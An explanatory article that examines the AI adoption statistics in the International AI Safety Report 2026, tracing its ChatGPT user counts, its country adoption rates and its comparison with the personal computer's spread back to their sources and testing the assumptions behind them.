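# Global AI adoption figures in the International AI Safety Report 2026

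## The Report's adoption figures and their sources

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (the Report) reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It came out on 3 February 2026, a year after the first edition. Most of it covers what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how developers and governments might limit that harm. A few sentences cover how many people use AI, how fast it has spread, and where.

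World leaders mandated the series in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The UK Government commissioned the Report and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work and has final responsibility for the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led a writing team of more than 30. An advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN commented on drafts, as did reviewers from civil society and industry. The writers kept full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations.

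For this edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and disruption of the labour market are in; bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the first edition covered, are out. The writers drew on evidence published before December 2025. Where the summary has people "now" using AI, the reader should therefore think of 2025 at the latest. (Two shorter Key Updates came out between the editions, the second of them in November 2025 on technical safeguards and risk management, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *Second key update* (2025).)

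### Why a safety report counts users

User numbers matter to a safety report mainly because they convert rates into numbers of people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that around 0.07% of the chatbot's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues multiply this rate by 700 million weekly users and get about 490,000 people. They add that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, so the figure is only an estimate of how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT. Any error in the user count changes that estimate proportionally. If the true base were a fifth larger, the estimate would be 588,000. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Report gives no headcount for this group, but 0.15% of 700 million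 is just over a million people.

The speed of AI adoption matters because major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into force, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. In their chapter on jobs, Bengio and colleagues say the pace of adoption will help determine how large the effects on work are. They write that workers and governments will have more time to adapt if AI spreads slowly and its abilities stay narrow and grow gradually. Wide use also creates shared points of failure. Applications in healthcare, finance and education run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect all three sectors.

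Differences in adoption between countries matter because AI poses different problems at different levels of use. In a country where half of all adults use AI, the government may worry about dependence on chatbots or about young people who cannot find a first job. These worries are more distant where hardly anyone uses it, and the government may worry instead that richer countries will collect the gains. The Report cites one estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

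### The same figures in several wordings

The best-known version of the adoption figures appears near the front of the Report, on a page headed "Key developments since the 2025 Report". Bengio and colleagues write there that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies such as the personal computer, and that "at least 700 million people" use leading AI systems weekly. They add that over 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption rates "likely remain below 10%" across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

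A few pages later, the Introduction gives a larger figure, stating that "almost a billion people" use general-purpose AI in their daily lives for work and learning. It provides no reference, time period or list of products for this figure. The total may include users of other chatbots as well as ChatGPT. If so, anyone who uses two products may be counted twice, and readers cannot check. The Introduction is more careful than the earlier passage about the speed of adoption, stating that AI has spread faster than many previous technologies "in some places".

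The body of the Report is even more specific. According to section 2.1.2, on manipulation, 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, up from 200 million a year before. Section 2.3.1, on the labour market, limits the speed comparison to the United States. It puts adoption above 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and "under 10% in many lower-income economies". Section 3.1 mentions "billions of users", but that refers to the combined reach of all the applications built on a small number of models. That total might include a patient whose hospital runs such an application, even if the patient has never opened a chatbot.

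The Office of the Chair's press release follows the summary page closely. Most of its changes are stylistic, such as "over half" for "over 50%". One more substantive change is that rates that "likely remain" below 10% became "estimated adoption rates" that remain below 10%, which is a fair description. News coverage was less exact. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an English-language article from the German news site heise online, omitted both "at least" and "likely". It also joined the first two claims with "thus", implying that having 700 million users proves that AI spread faster than the PC. A user count for one year can't prove this because it doesn't show how fast people adopted computers in the 1980s.

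### From the summary back to the sources

The page of key developments has no reference numbers, so readers have to trace its claims by matching them with sentences and figure captions in the body. The reference numbers there lead to three works.

The 700 million figure comes from entry 117, *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues that OpenAI published. The speed comparison comes from entry 239, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a 2024 working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which Bick, Blandin and Deming report on surveys of American adults. Both claims about national rates are based on entry 773, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra and colleagues, which gives Microsoft's estimate of AI use by country. It appeared in November 2025, weeks before the Report's cut-off.

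| Claim | Source | Date of source | Place | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems weekly | Chatterji and colleagues (entry 117*) | 2025 | Worldwide | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| AI has spread faster than the personal computer | Bick, Blandin and Deming (entry 239) | 2024 | United States | Adults aged 18 to 64 |
| Over 50% of the population uses AI in some countries | Misra and colleagues (entry 773*) | 2025 | United Arab Emirates, Singapore | Working-age population |
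| Adoption is likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America | Misra and colleagues (entry 773*) | 2025 | Many lower-income economies | Working-age population |
| Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI (Introduction) | None given | None given | Worldwide | Not stated |

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside a reference in the Report if a for-profit AI company published the work, or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Entries 117 and 773 have one and entry 239 does not. The asterisk does not indicate whether a figure is accurate. Nobody is better placed than OpenAI to count ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI also gains from a large number, and outsiders cannot repeat the count. The summary page has no references and so no asterisks, and a minister who reads only the front of the Report will not learn that two companies with AI products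 to sell supplied three of the four claims. Both companies also appear in the Report's list of industry reviewers. The sources are not entirely separate, because Deming is an author of both the OpenAI study and the American one, though the two use different data.

The summary's wording is broader than the body's in several places, and some of the broadening is harmless. For example, the summary refers to "leading AI systems", but the figure covers only ChatGPT. If 700 million people use ChatGPT, then "at least" 700 million use leading AI systems, so the sentence is true, assuming that one account is one person. But a reader can't tell that the figure leaves out people who use Gemini or Claude and not ChatGPT.

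The speed claim is harder to defend because its evidence comes from a survey of Americans, and the summary does not mention a country. The same sentence gives a worldwide user count, so almost any reader would take the speed claim as worldwide too. AI may well have outpaced the personal computer in India or Nigeria, but a US survey cannot show that. Adding "in the US", as section 2.3.1 does, would have fixed the problem.

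"Population" is also too broad. The caption to the Report's world map says that over half of the *working-age* population uses AI tools in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. "Some countries" suggests a longer list, but these are the only two the Report names as being above half.

The body of the Report groups countries by income, while the summary groups them by region. These groupings only partly overlap. Lower-income economies are common in Africa, Asia and Latin America, but Asia also includes high-income countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The words "much of" keep the summary accurate but don't identify which countries it means. The summary also says "likely", while section 2.3.1 says "under 10%" without qualification. The qualification is justified because Microsoft worked mainly from Windows computers and adjusted for differences in computer ownership and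 for use on phones, and its estimates depend more on that adjustment in places where few people own a computer.

### What an adoption figure consists of

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that used AI in a stated period. As a fraction:

adoption rate = people in the population who used AI during the period ÷ all people in the population

The 700 million figure is a weekly count of users, given without a denominator. Divided by the roughly eight billion people alive, it comes to a little under 9%. The share would be higher if the same count were divided by only adults or people with internet access.

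An adoption rate depends on which population is used as the denominator. Suppose a country has 10 million inhabitants, of whom 6.5 million are of working age, and half of these use AI. Those 3.25 million users are 50% of the working-age population but 32.5% of all inhabitants. For the rate to be 50% of "the population" in the ordinary sense, half of the remaining 3.5 million people, who include infants and the very old, would also have to use AI.

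Section 2.3.1 uses four denominators. The speed comparison uses American adults aged 18 to 64, and the map uses each country's working-age population. Bengio and colleagues also report that 30% of US workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% did by the middle of 2025. They write that usage in the US varies from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, but these figures come from a survey of use by firms, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. The 46% for workers is compatible with the 18% for information-sector firms, partly because the firm survey is from 2024 and partly because an employee may use a chatbot at work without the employer knowing or counting it.

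A longer counting period also includes more people. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a month is in every monthly count but only about one in four weekly counts. A weekly active user is an account that used a product at least once in a given week. The phrase "every week" in section 2.1.2 describes more regular use than that, since many of the accounts counted in one week may be absent the next.

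Finally, researchers and companies measure AI use in different ways. In a survey, researchers question a sample of people and scale up the answers. They can ask about every product, as well as age and occupation, but the results depend on people remembering what they did and recognising AI when they use it. Telemetry is usage data that software sends automatically to its maker. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it covers only the devices or programs that send it, and the maker has to estimate the rest. Similarly, OpenAI's count of its own users can cover everyone who uses one product, but not those who use its rivals.

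In their labour market section, Bengio and colleagues list adoption data among the evidence gaps and note that figures by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States. Most studies of AI and employment therefore rely on "AI exposure", a measure of how far AI could affect the tasks in a job, whether or not people in that job have used it.

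## What "700 million weekly users" counts

The 700 million figure is OpenAI's own count of ChatGPT users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 700 million weekly active users by the end of July 2025. Six of the paper's seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The paper uses company records of how many messages each user sent each day since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. These records cover the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro at the time) but not the plans OpenAI sells to businesses and universities.

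### Who is an active user

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), a later release of usage statistics, defines active users as those who have sent a message in the preceding seven days. Someone who asks for one recipe in a week therefore counts the same as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day, and someone who only rereads an old conversation isn't counted.

The 2026 release leaves out users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. The 700 million figure probably includes teenagers, because Chatterji and colleagues say their growth records cover all usage on consumer plans, and they mention removing under-18s only from the samples of messages they classified.

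This affects the paper's estimate, derived from the count, that users make up "nearly 10%" of the world's adults. The world has fewer than six billion adults, because more than two billion of its roughly eight billion people are under 18. If every account belonged to a different adult, the share would be about 12%. The researchers may have lowered the figure to account for teenagers and duplicate accounts, or they may have rounded down. The sentence's footnote doesn't give the number of adults they used.

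### Accounts and people

OpenAI counts email addresses and browser cookies, and can't count people directly. According to the same footnote, each email address counts as one user when people log in, so a person with a work address and a private one may count as two. When people don't log in, which OpenAI has allowed since April 2024, each cookie counts as one user. (A cookie is a small file that a website leaves in a browser to recognise it later.) A logged-out person who clears their cookies and comes back is counted as a new user, and one who opens ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop in the same week is counted twice. People who log in at home but not at work are also counted twice unless OpenAI can link the two, though the footnote doesn't cover this case.

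Other errors make the count too low. A couple may share one paid account, and a teacher may type in questions for a whole class. The missing business plans make little difference. Samaa TV reported that OpenAI included business and education plans when it announced in August 2025 that it expected to reach 700 million weekly users that week. It had five million paying business users at the time, or 0.7% of the total, too few to change the rounded figure. The count also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models only through other companies' software, and neither the announcement nor the paper gives a number for them.

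The relation between the two quantities is:

people = accounts × (1 − share of duplicates) + people who use someone else's account

Chatterji and colleagues expect the number of accounts "to somewhat exceed" the number of people, so they think duplicate accounts outweigh shared ones. They don't say by how much. If 5% of the accounts were duplicates, 700 million accounts would belong to 665 million people. If 20% were duplicates, they would belong to 560 million. Neither figure includes the additional people who share an account.

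Logged-out use also complicates the growth figures. The paper gives more than 100 million *logged-in* weekly users one year after launch, almost 350 million after two years, and more than 700 million *total* weekly users in July 2025. If the 350 million figure also covers only logged-in users, as the paper's wording suggests, part of the doubling in those eight months comes from counting a wider group. That part is hard to estimate because the researchers say only that logged-out users were a minority, which could mean 5% or 45%.

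### Whether "at least" is right

To get from ChatGPT's users to the users of all leading AI systems, one needs the number of people who use at least one product, and this number depends on how many people use more than one. For two products with *a* and *b* users:

larger of *a* and *b* ≤ people who use either ≤ *a* + *b*

Suppose one product has 700 million users and another has 400 million. The number of people who use at least one of them is 700 million if everyone who uses the smaller product also uses the larger one, 900 million if half of them do, and 1.1 billion if none do. For any number of products, the total is at least the largest single count and at most the sum of all the counts.

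The true total is usually some way below the ceiling. If six billion people were online and chose their chatbots independently, about 47 million would use both products (700 million × 400 million ÷ 6 billion), and the total would be about 1.05 billion. But the actual overlap is larger, because someone who already uses one chatbot is more likely to try another than someone who has never used any.

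The figure of 700 million is a reliable minimum only if each user counted is a different person. If 10% of ChatGPT's accounts were duplicates, ChatGPT would have 630 million users, and the Report's statement would be true only if at least 70 million other people used a rival product. That is likely, given the size of the rivals.

The Report's figure also left a margin for error because it was old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). He said this almost two months before the Report's cut-off for evidence. If the 800 million were accounts, more than one in eight would have to be duplicates for ChatGPT alone to have fewer than 700 million users. "At least 700 million" was therefore a safe and rather low claim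 for late 2025.

### Whether "almost a billion" fits

The counts for other products help readers judge whether the Introduction's unsourced figure of almost a billion users is plausible. Google said in October 2025 that its Gemini app had more than 650 million *monthly* users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, had a billion monthly users. Most other products available outside China had far fewer users. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that in April 2025 ChatGPT received more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Microsoft's Copilot.

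Adding a monthly count to a weekly one requires knowing how often people return. If the same people used Gemini every week, its weekly count would equal its monthly count of 650 million. If each user came only once a month, the weekly count would average about 150 million, since a month has about 4.3 weeks. With ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users included, the total for the two products could range from 800 million, if everyone who uses Gemini in a given week also uses ChatGPT, to 1.45 billion, if all of Gemini's users come every week and none of them use ChatGPT.

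"Almost a billion" is within this range. If it means 950 million, 150 million people must use some other product but not ChatGPT in a given week. With the Report's own figure of 700 million, that number rises to 250 million. Both are believable, so the summary and the Introduction don't contradict each other. But the range is wide enough to include "over a billion" too.

If the Introduction means monthly users, its figure is probably too low, because the total must be at least as large as the count for any single product, and Meta AI alone had a billion. Many of those people may have come across the assistant in a search bar while searching for a friend's profile, and would not say they use AI "for work and learning". They could reasonably be excluded, but the total then depends on which uses are counted, and the Introduction doesn't explain its choice.

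Even for a single product, weekly and monthly figures can be hard to compare. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. OpenAI had reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. We can't conclude from these figures that nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT in a month uses it every week, because Sensor Tower estimated app users from outside the company, while OpenAI also counts website users and counts some people twice.

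### The estimate of 490,000 people in crisis

Bengio and colleagues multiplied OpenAI's rate of 0.07% by 700 million users to get 490,000, but the two figures come from different months. OpenAI published the rate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, three weeks after Altman announced 800 million users. The newsletter Platformer applied the same rate to the newer count and got 560,000, which is 70,000 more people.

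The rate is much less certain than the base. OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may "change materially" as methods improve, and says it measured "possible signs" of mental health emergencies. The Report describes these as signs "consistent with" acute crises, which is slightly firmer wording.

Automated detection makes two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine, and recall is the share of genuine cases that the system flags. If 0.07% is simply the share of users whom the system flags, then:

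users with genuine signs = users flagged × precision ÷ recall

When precision and recall are equal, the false alarms and missed cases cancel out and 490,000 is right. If half of the flags are false alarms and the system misses nobody, the true number is 245,000. If every flag is genuine but the system catches only half of the cases, it is 980,000. OpenAI gives neither precision nor recall for this estimate, but says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, then among a million people the test will flag about 100 who are ill and about 1,000 who are healthy.

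The table shows how the result moves when the rate is half or double OpenAI's estimate, and when the base is larger.

| Weekly users | Rate of 0.035% | Rate of 0.07% | Rate of 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million (July 2025) | 245,000 | 490,000 | 980,000 |
| 800 million (October 2025) | 280,000 | 560,000 | 1,120,000 |
| 1.2 billion (September 2026) | 420,000 | 840,000 | 1,680,000 |

For 2025, uncertainty about the number of users matters less than uncertainty about the rate. If a fifth of the 700 million accounts were duplicates, the estimate would fall to 392,000, while an error of a factor of two in the rate would halve or double it. Rounding alone allows a range of 455,000 to 525,000 people, because the true rate could be anywhere from 0.065% to 0.075%. The bottom row also assumes that the October 2025 rate still applied a year later, after OpenAI's models and user base had changed.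 The multiplication further assumes that logged-out visitors, who may send one question and leave, show these signs as often as everyone else.

Each flag seems to rest on only a few messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Chatterji and colleagues put the weekly total at 18 billion messages in July 2025, so about 1.8 million messages a week would show such signs, an average of just under four for each of the 490,000 users. Because OpenAI rounded the 0.01%, the average could be anywhere from about two to six. That is far too little evidence for a diagnosis, though it may be enough for a worried friend to ask questions.

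The number of people who show signs over a year depends on how much the weekly groups overlap, just as the total number of users across products depends on how many people use more than one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 490,000, if the same people show signs every week, to about 25 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement where in that range the total falls.

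For the same reason, OpenAI's categories cannot simply be added together to get a total number of users. Besides the 0.07% and the 0.15% with signs of emotional attachment, the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It notes that some users fall into more than one group. On a base of 700 million, between 1.05 million and 2.59 million people are therefore in at least one group.

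"Hundreds of thousands of users a week" would be a fair description of the Report's result, because the rate is not precise enough to support the two significant digits in 490,000.

### From 700 million to 1.2 billion

OpenAI's count has kept rising since the Report came out, but the company has not always counted the same thing. In late February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. On 28 July The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion. OpenAI had hoped to reach that number by the end of 2025, as The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) also notes. Three days later OpenAI announced "more than one billion active users", in a statement quoted by CTV News. The statement described the reach of OpenAI's models, not of ChatGPT, and did not say whether the users were active weekly or monthly. On 13 August OpenAI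 (2026) reported more than one billion *weekly* users, but for all its products together.

A new figure for ChatGPT itself came on 29 September, at OpenAI's developer conference: more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). OpenAI repeated it at a press briefing in early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. This is about 70% more than the Report's figure. The growth was far from steady:

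| Period | Rise in weekly ChatGPT users | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to early August 2025 | 500 to 700 million | about 45 million |
| August to early October 2025 | 700 to 800 million | about 50 million |
| October 2025 to late February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | about 20 million |
| Late February to late July 2026 | 900 million to almost 1 billion | about 20 million |
| Late July to late September 2026 | almost 1 billion to 1.2 billion | about 100 million |

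The last row is odd because ChatGPT apparently gained 200 million users in two months, after ten months of gaining about 20 million a month. Part of the jump may be an artefact of round numbers, since OpenAI usually reports that it has passed a threshold and not by how much. New products and the return of students in September may also have helped. OpenAI may have begun to count more kinds of use as ChatGPT, but the separate figure it gave at the September conference for ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, more than 35 million weekly users, is too small to explain the jump. The cause isn't clear from the public statements. They also don't show much growth since September, as the December figure was the same.

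Comparisons with older products also mix weekly and monthly counts. ChatGPT took under four years to reach a billion weekly users, while Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. But Facebook's figure, reached in 2012, counted monthly users. A billion weekly users is harder to reach, so the comparison understates ChatGPT's lead.

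The new figures don't remove the doubt about duplicate accounts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* raised it again in December 2026, based on OpenAI's own 2025 paper. But duplicates now matter very little to whether the Report's sentence is true. About 42% of the 1.2 billion accounts would have to be duplicates before ChatGPT alone had fewer than 700 million users, and people who use only Gemini, Meta AI or Claude would add to that total. "At least 700 million" remains true in late 2026, but a policymaker who uses it as an estimate of current use will be too low by about half a billion accounts.

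Paying subscribers are less likely than weekly users to be counted twice, since few people pay for the same product on two accounts. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December, about one in twelve weekly users. Faisal notes that this total includes businesses, while the 50 million that OpenAI gave in February covered only consumer plans. DoNews gives more than nine million paying business users for February, which brings the comparable starting point to about 59 million. The total has therefore risen by about 70% since February, rather than doubling.

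## Whether AI has spread faster than the personal computer

The speed of adoption is the adoption rate a given time after a chosen starting date, usually the technology's launch. We can compare two technologies by the share of people each had reached the same number of years after launch, or by how long each took to reach the same share. Choosing a launch date for either method takes judgement, because most technologies begin as expensive or half-working versions that few people buy. Suppose a fifth of a population uses some machine today. If it came out four years ago, its adoption rate has risen by an average of five percentage points a year. If we count a clumsy earlier model from ten years ago as the launch, the average is two points a year.

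Bengio and colleagues write that people have adopted AI "faster than previous technologies like the personal computer". They rely on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a study by the economists Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard. The economists asked Americans about AI in almost the same words that the US government had used to ask about computers forty years earlier.

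### A survey modelled on one from 1984

The economists used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. In June 2024, they tested questions about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) on 2,551 people. They then asked the full set of questions to 5,014 people in August and 5,329 in November.

The respondents come from a panel of about 15 million people whom the survey company Qualtrics recruits online and pays for each completed survey. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by sex, age, education, income and other characteristics. It drops those who rush through the questions. The researchers then give more weight to answers from groups with too few respondents, such as 18- to 24-year-olds.

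Calling the survey "nationally representative" means that the weighted sample resembles the country on the characteristics the researchers measured. It might still contain too many people who like new technology. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same survey, acknowledges this risk and reports that the survey matches government figures on hours worked, earnings and working from home, which the researchers had not used to select the sample.

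The most useful check comes from the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 said they had ever used ChatGPT. In the economists' survey, 29% said they used it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked at least six months earlier, which should make its figure lower, but also asked about *ever* having used ChatGPT, which should make it higher. Still, AI's lead over the PC would disappear only if the makeup of the economists' panel accounted for about half of the reported AI users, and the Pew result does not suggest an error that large.

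The team modeled its questions on the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. In October 1984 the survey's interviewers began asking people with jobs, "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" They also asked about computer use at home. Deming told the Harvard Gazette, in *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, that the team copied the wording and order of these questions so that it could compare the technologies directly.

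For AI, the survey asked people with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and, separately, whether they used it outside their job. It asked people without a job whether they used it. Anyone who answered yes to any of these questions counted as a user. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI that gave ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. About a quarter said they had never heard of generative AI. They skipped the questions about use and counted as non-users, even if they had used it without knowing the term.

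### The launch dates and the first result

For computers, the economists had government survey data from six years between 1984 and 2003. For the internet, they had data from the same survey for 2001 to 2009 and estimates by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that start in 1995.

They measured each technology's spread from the launch of what they judged to be its first mass-market product. They dated the PC from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation closed its own network and allowed commercial traffic. They disclose in a footnote that they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, though the dates are conventional.

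In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August of that year. The PC had reached about 20% after three years and the internet after two. The comparison somewhat favored the PC, because the government's first computer survey came 38 months after the IBM PC's release, while the first full AI survey came less than 21 months after ChatGPT's.

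AI's early lead came almost entirely from use outside work. According to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), 28% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024, while 25% had used computers for theirs in 1984. When the economists pooled the August and November surveys, the figure for work fell to 27%. Outside work, 34% of adults used AI, against 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. (The PC's overall rate of 20% is lower than its rate at work because the overall rate includes people without jobs.)

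The economists therefore described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's and claimed a lead only for use overall. The distinction matters because, in the body of the Report, Bengio and colleagues make the comparison in the labour market section, where readers are probably thinking about AI at work. The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the last before the Report's cut-off for evidence, still showed that AI and the PC had spread equally fast at work.

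Early users of AI and computers were similar in most respects. Workers with a university degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI in 2024, and the same was true of computers in 1984. Workers under 50 were also more likely than older workers to use the technology in both years. Sex was the exception, as men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI at work, whereas women had been 6 points more likely than men to use computers. This was mainly because most secretaries were women and their offices had computerised early.

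### Revisions and newer readings

The economists have revised the paper four times since September 2024. Their figure for late 2024 was still "nearly 40 percent" in February 2025, but 45% by the revision of 27 October. Both figures describe the same months, so the difference isn't growth. The abstracts don't explain the change.

The claim about work changed later. The October 2025 abstract of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* says that AI has spread "as fast as" the PC at work, while the abstract of the 2026 version, published in *Management Science*, says that it has spread faster. The journal version also says that AI's lead over the PC is even larger for overall adoption. Both abstracts give the same adoption figures, including 27% of workers using AI for their job in the previous week.

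Bick, Blandin and Deming now publish a quarterly tracker that includes the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. They last updated both in August 2026.

| Quarter | Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
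| First quarter of 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

The overall rate has risen by roughly ten percentage points a year. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put it at 54.6% for August 2025, up ten points in twelve months. The tracker now gives 54.5%. Measured from the 39.4% first published for August 2024, the rise is 15 points, but about a third of this comes from the later upward revision of the 2024 figure. The dip in use at work at the end of 2024 may be chance, since each survey reaches about 3,500 workers and sampling error alone can move a result by 1.5 points either way.

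The newer readings also make it possible to compare AI and the personal computer at the same age. The team ran its first survey of 2026 in February, 38 months after ChatGPT's launch, and October 1984 was 38 months after the IBM PC's launch. The figure for AI use outside work comes from a third series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

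| 38 months after launch | Computer (October 1984) | Generative AI (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults aged 18 to 64 | 20% | 57.9% |
| Workers, for their job | 25% | 43.4% |
| All adults, outside work (at home, for computers) | 5% | 51.3% |

AI is now clearly ahead of the personal computer at work too, by 18 points. It has also kept its lead over the internet, passing 60% adoption among Americans in about three and a half years, compared with the seven years the internet took to reach that level.

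### The argument in steps

The numbers support the Report's sentence only if several other things are true:

1. The launches of 1981 and 2022 are comparable starting dates.
2. People who say they "use" AI mean roughly what people meant in 1984 when they said they used a computer.
3. The comparison is still fair although AI is cheap to try and runs on devices and networks that people already had.
4. What holds for Americans of working age also holds for the world.

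### Earlier starting dates

Three popular personal computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, came out in 1977, before the IBM PC. Bick and colleagues point out in a footnote that starting from 1977 would make the PC's spread look slower. They chose the IBM PC because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units.

AI's launch could also be dated earlier. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020, though without a chatbot that the public could open and use. The next table shows the early comparison recalculated, using the original 39% figure for AI.

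| Starting date | Age when measured | Share reached | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC, from the 1977 models | about 7 years | 20% | 3 points |
| PC, from the IBM PC (1981) | 3.2 years | 20% | 6 points |
| Internet, from 1995 | about 2 years | 20% | 10 points |
| AI, from GPT-3 (2020) | 4.2 years | 39% | 9 points |
| AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | 1.7 years | 39% | 23 points |

AI spread faster than the PC under every combination of these dates, but only as fast as the internet when counted from GPT-3. The 2026 figure puts AI slightly ahead of the internet again, since about 62% of adults used AI six years after GPT-3 and the internet took seven years to reach 60%.

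Computer use rose fairly steadily from 20% in year three to 70% in year 22, so it must have passed 39% at around year ten. AI use reached 39% in August 2024. For AI to have spread only as fast as the personal computer, it would have to have launched in about 2014, years before anyone could use a product like ChatGPT.

In a note to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research group Epoch AI considers a similar objection and argues that language models from before about 2020 were too weak to count as the same technology. But the note also mentions a harder case, that Google may have used transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to run its search engine for billions of people before ChatGPT existed. If hidden uses like this count as AI, AI started earlier and reached far more people, most of whom would not have known to mention it in a survey. The 2022 launch date suits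 generative AI that people knowingly use, which is a narrower category than the Report's term "AI" covers.

The PC's date has a similar problem. The 1984 question was about "a computer", so a bank clerk at a terminal connected to a mainframe could answer yes without ever having used a PC. Some workplaces had such terminals before 1981. The 20% therefore probably includes some people who used only other kinds of computer, which makes the PC's spread look faster than it was.

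### What counts as use

Both questions are about current use, and neither sets a minimum frequency. Someone who used a chatbot twice last month can answer yes, and so could someone in 1984 who occasionally looked up stock levels on the office computer.

In the AI survey's pooled results from 2024, 39.6% of adults used generative AI, 32.3% had used it in the previous week and 9.2% had used it every day. Even the weekly figure was well above the PC's 20% in 1984. But the PC was ahead on daily use if more than 46% of computer users in 1984 used one every day (9.2 ÷ 20), which seems quite likely, given how many were secretaries and other office staff who worked at a computer. Among workers, 9% used AI every working day, so the PC was ahead at work if more than 36% of those who used computers there did so daily.

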